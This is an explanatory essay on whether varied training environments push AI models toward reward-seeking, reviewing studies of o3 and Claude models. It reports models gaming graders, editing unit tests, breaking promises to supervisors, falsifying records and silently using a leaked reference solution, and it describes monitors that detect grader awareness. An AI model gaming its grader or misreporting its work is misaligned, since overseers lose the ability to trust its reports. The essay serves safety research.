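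*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) discusses the broader problem in open-ended search, where a system keeps producing new things without a fixed end goal. It distinguishes what the designer wants, the incentive that drives the search, and the incentives that the resulting agents acquire. It compares the designer to the regulator of an economy, who sets the conditions but does not choose the products. In a curriculum, choosing learnable tasks is therefore only an indirect way to get useful ones, and an agent trained on the chosen tasks may acquire a goal that differs from both the designer's aim and the selection rule.

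Ecoffet and colleagues also propose research on "selective discovery", which means finding desirable results without ever trying catastrophic ones. Their simplest test is to discover as many different robot behaviors as possible without trying any that crash into a wall. An equivalent test for a task curriculum would be to find new, useful tasks without training on any that reward an exploit. This would be harder to score because an exploit is often more difficult to detect than a crash.

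Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) later raised the same concern about judges of interestingness in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, warning that these judges may be poor proxies for human values and may favor results that are novel but misleading or repetitive. They accept the counterargument that open-ended search makes models more robust by finding difficult cases for them, but argue that the same search can produce failures that are harder to predict.

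One of their proposals is for people to filter which results the system can build on, though they acknowledge that human review does not scale well. It would be manageable for the 16 successful tasks in OMNI-EPIC's short run, but much harder for a suite with tens of thousands of environments.

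## The argument that variety shifts the proxy to the grader

A varied suite makes most tricks unreliable, but every attempt in every environment still gets its reward from a grader. An agent that works out what each grader rewards can therefore do well across the whole suite. The argument runs as follows:

1. As tasks become more varied, surface cues and particular tricks stop predicting reward.
2. A grader still decides the reward in every environment.
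3. A capable model can represent the grader, meaning that it can infer what the grader probably checks from the instructions, the files and its earlier training.
4. Where graders make mistakes, acting on that knowledge earns more reward than doing the task as intended.
5. Training on a varied suite therefore favors reward-seeking.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, makes much the same argument. The usual remedy for a proxy goal is to add environments in which the proxy and the intended goal require different behavior, for example by randomizing the coin's position in CoinRun. It argues that this remedy may fail against reward-seeking, because an agent that correctly predicts the grader gets full reward in the new environments too.

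### Three policies in an invented suite

Suppose an agent is skilled enough to carry out any policy perfectly, and rewards are 0 or 1. As before, α is the share of distinguishing environments, and f is the fraction of those in which the grader sides with the proxy. In the rest of the suite, either goal earns full reward. With f = 0.2, three policies have these average returns:

| Policy | Average return | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 |
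|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue the intended goal | 1 − αf | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Pursue one fixed proxy | 1 − α(1 − f) | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Do whatever the grader rewards | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Variety that raises α hurts the fixed proxy most. The intended goal's lead over it grows from 0.06 to 0.30, as the argument from variety predicts. But the reward-seeker's lead over the intended goal also grows, from 0.02 to 0.10. To keep that lead at 0.02, the developer would have to reduce f from 20% to 4%. An optimizer with a tolerance of 0.02 could settle on the intended goal in the first suite but not in the second.

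No agent can always predict the grader, so the third policy's return is unrealistically high. An agent that guesses wrong in a fraction m of the distinguishing environments gets a return of 1 − αm, which beats the intended goal only if m is less than f. If f is 0.2, a model that misjudges the grader in 30% of these environments would do better to pursue the intended goal, however varied the suite is, while a stronger model that misjudges it in 10% would do better to follow the grader.

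Studying the grader may also take effort. If this effort lowers the agent's reward by 0.05 in every environment, a perfect reward-seeker earns 0.95. That is less than a policy with the intended goal earns when α is 0.1, but more than it earns when α is 0.5, so in this case variety changes which policy is best.

All of this assumes that f stays the same as the suite grows. It could rise if the generator starts producing tasks it cannot grade well, or fall if the new tasks have answers that a program can check exactly. If f is zero, the intended goal and reward-seeking earn the same average reward at every α.

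Variety in the graders matters as well as variety in the tasks. An agent can exploit a flaw that all the graders share with a single trick, but it has to look for flaws one at a time when they differ from grader to grader. Replacing one shared flaw with many different ones could therefore make a narrow habit less likely and reward-seeking more likely, at least in a model that is good at finding flaws.

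### Which motives would training select?

In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed a "behavioral selection model" for predicting what AI systems will want. In their account, training selects among "cognitive patterns", the processes inside an AI system that drive its actions. The follow-up post *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* restates the central question as which patterns lead to actions in training that cause those same patterns to survive into deployment.

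The post gives three prominent answers. *Fitness-seekers* want to survive selection, or want something closely tied to it, such as reward, as an end in itself. *Schemers* want the same thing as a means to long-term power. *Kludges* are collections of proxies that happened to work on the training tasks, such as hard-coding test cases and flattering the user. In the ideal case, all three behave identically in training, including exploiting graders whenever that increases reward, but they could behave very differently afterward. A capable reward-seeker would have reason to look for new ways to get reward, while a kludge is unlikely to pursue strategies very different from those it practised.

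Variety should make kludges less likely. A few proxies might cover a suite with ten kinds of task, but a suite with a thousand kinds would need many more. A reward-seeker needs only one aim and the ability to predict graders. This is an inference from the model, and the post does not rank the three. A large network may have room for a long list of proxies. The post also says that the model leaves out reflection and deliberation, which might be the main influence on an AI system's motives.

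The second premise has a small-scale analogy in Brown and Young's maze agents, which came to value a repeated feature more and a new one less. Brown and Young connect this effect to "gradient starvation", in which a feature that already predicts success suppresses the learning of others. In a varied suite, the presence of a grader might be such a feature.

The agents' preferences were also fairly coherent. For each agent, Brown and Young fitted a single score per object to some of the agent's choices between pairs. These scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. A value that training strengthens in this way can therefore guide behavior in situations absent from training.

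The analogy is loose, because a cross is visible in the maze, while an agent usually has to infer what its grader checks. The maze agents also paid more attention to shape than to color, so what they learned depended on which features were easy to pick up as well as on which ones recurred. Finally, every environment has instructions as well as a grader, so "do what the instructions ask" is as general a strategy as "do what the grader rewards". The two strategies differ only where the instructions and the grader disagree, which is why f matters so much.

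### Reasoning about graders during o3's training

The third premise has the most direct evidence. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a stage of reinforcement learning that aimed to improve the model's capabilities, before any safety training. They looked for "metagaming", which they define as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. In a test about falsifying records, for example, the model's written reasoning included discussion of whether a language model or a keyword search would score its answer.

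The model recognized that it was in an alignment test in 2% of attempts at the start of this stage and 20.6% by the end, although the training did not include alignment environments. This specific awareness stayed at zero on capability tests, but metagaming in general became more common on both kinds of test. The model also searched its surroundings more often for a grader it assumed was there.

Longer reasoning does not seem to explain the increase. In the test about falsifying records, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same. In another test, reasoning about evaluation increased over the course of training when the model was told that a score above some threshold would block its deployment, but not when it was told that a score below the threshold would. The reasoning therefore depended on what the model stood to gain, which we would not expect from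 a verbal tic.

A language model did the counting, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya chose the five tests they studied most closely for technical reasons. More importantly, a model can reason about a grader at length and still do what the user asked. In a test with a survey about the AI's own wish for power, the model's reasoning covered more ideas about what might earn reward as training went on, but it took misaligned actions about as often at the end of training as at the start.

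*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a test of what o3 did when a direct instruction conflicted with a hint that an odd number would earn reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early checkpoint or the released o3. It did so when the hint used words like "reward", "score" or "grade", but not when it used a word for something undesirable, such as "cost" or "loss". It even followed a hint written in an esoteric programming language, which it had to decode by reasoning alone.

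Two results make it less likely that the model simply misread an odd prompt, perhaps by taking the hint as the real instruction. Telling the model that following the hint would be misaligned did not entirely stop the behavior, and neither did warning it that people would review the reasoning behind any violation. The model sometimes dismissed this warning as a bluff. These results do not identify the motive, and commenters on the post disagreed about it at length. One side argues that the behavior could serve some further aim, since minor visible misbehavior would not usually stop a model's release. The other replies that a model with a hidden long-term aim would be foolish to give itself away in such an obvious test.

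### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A capable model may treat any grader preference stated in the prompt as a test, and respond to what it thinks the testers want. Højmark and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the model's beliefs through further training. They had a language model write thousands of fake articles, memos and papers about an imaginary world. In one version, OpenAI's code grader prefers list comprehensions and users prefer for-loops, which are two ways of building a list in Python. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The documents describe these preferences but never show an AI system acting on them.

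The researchers trained one copy of the model on each version, using about 4,600 documents for each party's preference. Both copies then wrote code, without any reminder of the documents. If R is the proportion of programs that use comprehensions, the measure is

gap = R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions).

If the first copy used comprehensions 90% of the time and the second 20% of the time, the gap would be 70 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that followed users would have a negative gap.

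The documents describe a second party's preference because, in early trials that described only one, models tended to assume that the other parties agreed. A model told that the grader liked comprehensions might therefore have used them to please the user. Giving the grader and the user opposing preferences removes this ambiguity.

Højmark and colleagues convert each rate R into log-odds, ln(R/(1 − R)), before subtracting, so that they can average over coding habits with different starting rates. On this scale, a change from 90% to 99% counts about as much as one from 50% to 90%.

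They measured four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training, with 36 retrained copies of each, on 14 coding tests and three matters of coding style. From the early to the late checkpoints, the average gap between the grader and each of the other three parties (users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law) grew in the grader's favor. The gaps among those three changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had simply learned the documents better, those gaps should have grown as well.

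The increase was clear on short Python tasks and on a promise-keeping test. It was smaller, and the evidence was mixed, on agentic programming exercises, which most resemble the environments in a generated suite. Højmark and colleagues suggest that models may recall the documents less often in such settings, so a small increase there could mean either less reward-seeking or a weaker measurement.

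Preferences about loops are harmless, so the researchers also tested a conflict between honesty and finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete its coding assignment only by using it. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set swaps these preferences. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

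| Checkpoint | Documents claim the grader rewards finishing | Documents claim the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had already been breaking its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the first set did not teach it to lie. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behavior. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, again produced a small difference at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

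### Does the measurement work?

Højmark and colleagues first checked their method on models with known preferences. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On the three other tests, it showed the version trained to please users leaning slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, partly because the original model already favored the grader. That is plausible, but a method biased towards graders would produce the same result. Such a bias would affect the size of any single gap more than the change from one o3 checkpoint to the next.

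A more independent check used two models that another organization, Redwood Research, had trained to reward-hack. Both had learned to pass coding tasks by editing the unit test files.

| Model | Average gap in the grader's favor, original | After reward-hacking training |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

These figures are for comprehensions on short Python tasks, averaged over the three rival parties. Redwood Research already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had a stronger tendency to reward hack than Kimi K2.5, which fits the results. The documents were also about OpenAI, so they may have been less relevant to Kimi K2.5, which comes from a different company.

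The documents never mentioned the exploit that these models had learned. If a model had learned only a narrow habit of editing test files, changing its beliefs about the grader should not change how it builds lists. The result is therefore better evidence of a general tendency to please graders than the rise in hard-coded answers that Khalifa and colleagues observed. That rise might partly have reflected a decline in honest work.

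A result from Redwood Research complicates the argument that variety leads to reward-seeking. Its models trained on coding tasks with unit tests and learned one main kind of exploit, yet at least one of them became much more responsive to graders. Frequent, successful exploitation may be enough to cause this change without a highly varied suite, and a suite with one shared flaw would allow plenty of it.

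### Grader awareness in Claude models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a similar tendency to reason about how a grader will score the model's outputs. Anthropic judged the effects on behavior to be modest but worth watching. According to Højmark and colleagues, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading.

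Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, has a more detailed analysis. Researchers sampled 50 random points from each coding transcript and used a natural language autoencoder to translate the model's internal activity at those points into short descriptions. Another Claude model then judged whether the descriptions showed *nominal* awareness of a grader, in which the model being studied merely registers that a grader exists, or *exploitative* awareness, in which it considers how to satisfy the grader.

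Anthropic had already sorted its coding environments by the risk that an agent could exploit a language-model grader. Both kinds of awareness were considerably more common in the high-risk group, and exploitative awareness occurred almost only there. Awareness also rose during training, mainly in that group. Most of it was nominal, and almost none appeared in the model's written reasoning.

This is the nearest thing to a comparison between environments within one suite, and it supports the fourth premise more than the second. Awareness of the grader was concentrated where modelling the grader was most likely to help. It should have been common everywhere if a grader's presence alone were enough to make an agent think about graders. The comparison is only correlational. Anthropic sorted the environments partly by the kinds of prompts and objectives they had, so the high-risk tasks may have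 prompted thoughts about graders for other reasons. The autoencoder's output can also include false content. A second method, which compared the model's activity with its response to phrases about being graded, gave consistent results, but a third method found nothing. All of this work used a version of the model that differs in important ways from the released one.

To see whether the awareness mattered, the researchers weakened the model's internal patterns associated with being graded as it worked. The model then showed fewer habits of presentation, such as flagging minor decisions as judgment calls or drawing attention to its own good conduct. Its training reward also fell, as Højmark and colleagues point out. The graders had apparently rewarded these habits, and awareness of a grader helped to produce them. But the habits are superficial, and Anthropic saw no serious increase in misaligned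 behavior when it suppressed the awareness.

One transcript from the same model shows how this could combine with a common flaw in generated suites. The model was working as a coding agent in a project whose Git history contained the reference solution. It acknowledged the solution in its reasoning and used it, but did not mention this in its final report. Where the model justified its choice, the autoencoder described reasoning that had to look like good engineering and not just like matching the grader. This is a single transcript interpreted with an unreliable tool, so it cannot show how often this happens.

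### Can more training remove reward-seeking?

Developers normally follow capabilities training with alignment training, which adds environments meant to reward honesty and compliance. In the terms used here, they add distinguishing environments with better graders. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the late o3 checkpoint with the released model, which had gone through such training:

| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
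|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying records | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Deliberately scoring low | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | not reported | not reported |

Schoen and Nitishinskaya caution that the apparent success in the first row could mean either that the model learned to behave well for the right reasons or that it learned not to write down its reasoning about graders. They were still working on a way to distinguish these explanations. In the second row, both measures got worse.

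Adding environments might not be enough. A model that is penalized after wrongly concluding that a test rewards obedience could learn to value honesty, or it could learn that this sort of test rewards honesty. The second lesson may be the smaller adjustment for a model that already reasons about graders, and it earns the same reward from then on. Similarly, in the invented comparison, the reward-seeker's return stays at 1 however many distinguishing environments the developer adds.

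Training environments without a grader cannot solve the problem, because they provide no reward to learn from. Developers can still test a model in environments where its work appears to go unchecked, which could reveal reward-seeking unless the model detects the test.

### Reward-seeking without faulty graders

The o3 run fits poorly with the fourth premise. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that observed successful reward hacking remained very low across all training environments during the period they studied. If reasoning about graders increased reward because graders made mistakes, one would expect the model to have exploited more of those mistakes.

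Some exploitation may have gone unnoticed. Rajan's audit found wrong fixes in training data that the developers had already filtered, and a count of observed hacks would not include cases like these. But reasoning about the grader may also help with honest work. Suppose that 10% of a suite's tasks leave the output format out of the instructions, and a careful agent guesses it correctly half the time. That agent loses 0.05 from its average score. An agent that infers what format the checking program expects could recover most of this loss without exploiting anything.

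Vague instructions may therefore encourage an agent to model its grader even if the grader makes no mistakes by the designers' own standards. If this was the main cause in o3's case, repairing graders would not be enough, and developers would also have to write more complete instructions. Reasoning about the grader could be harmless, since an agent may do it only when it is unsure what the user wants. The results on broken promises are harder to explain this way, because the documents stated clearly what OpenAI's leadership wanted and the late checkpoint usually did what the grader would reward instead.

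None of these studies varied the diversity of the training environments. The late o3 checkpoint had trained for longer than the early one, which also made it more capable. Højmark and colleagues examined several other explanations for the growing gap and found none that fit well, but their evidence comes from a single run of a single model, and they had to adjust the method extensively before it gave reliable results. One would expect the same trend whether variety favored reward-seeking or any long period of reinforcement learning did.

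An experiment could separate these possibilities by training copies of one model on four suites with the same number of tasks. Two suites would be varied and two narrow, and one of each pair would have planted grader errors. If the argument is right, variety should increase the gap in the grader's favor much more when the graders have errors than when they don't. An equal increase in both cases would suggest that the cause is vague instructions or something else that varied suites have in common.

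### From reward hacking to broader misalignment

Learning to exploit graders might also change how a model behaves in situations unrelated to grading. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic reported that rewarding overt hacks during training made their model more likely to misbehave on prompts unlike its training prompts. If that result is general, a flaw shared across a suite could cause misbehavior far beyond the suite's own tasks.

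Schoen and Nitishinskaya later ran some of the same tests on o3 and saw no misaligned behavior or reasoning, and no sign that the model had adopted the villainous persona other researchers had seen in models with this kind of broad misalignment. Anthropic's later work on Claude Mythos 5 linked grader awareness to habits of presentation but not to serious misconduct, though the company notes that it did not directly test whether such awareness makes a model more inclined to exploit success criteria. A direct test would artificially strengthen the awareness and check whether exploits increase.

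These findings do not contradict the 2025 result, because o3 rarely succeeded at reward hacking in training and so had little exposure to the supposed cause of the harm. The late checkpoint that passed those tests still falsified records in 95.2% of attempts in a test that pushed it strongly towards a goal. A model can apparently break rules readily when it expects a reward, without becoming malicious in general.

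How the model interprets the exploit may also matter. Højmark and colleagues describe "inoculation prompting", in which developers tell the model during training that the exploit is acceptable, so that the rewarded behavior is closer to what the instructions ask for. This partly reduces the spread of misalignment, although they cite work from 2026 in which it still led to undesirable behavior. The technique resembles Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, where cheating almost disappeared once the researchers withdrew an instruction to use the loophole.

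A generated suite could lead to either kind of training. If its false positives are mostly near misses that the agent takes for correct work, as in Zhang's experiment with short Python problems, they give the agent little practice at knowingly breaking rules. If the same leaked solution or forgeable result appears in thousands of environments whose instructions forbid using it, the agent practises knowingly breaking rules, and its training looks more like the Anthropic experiment than the o3 run.
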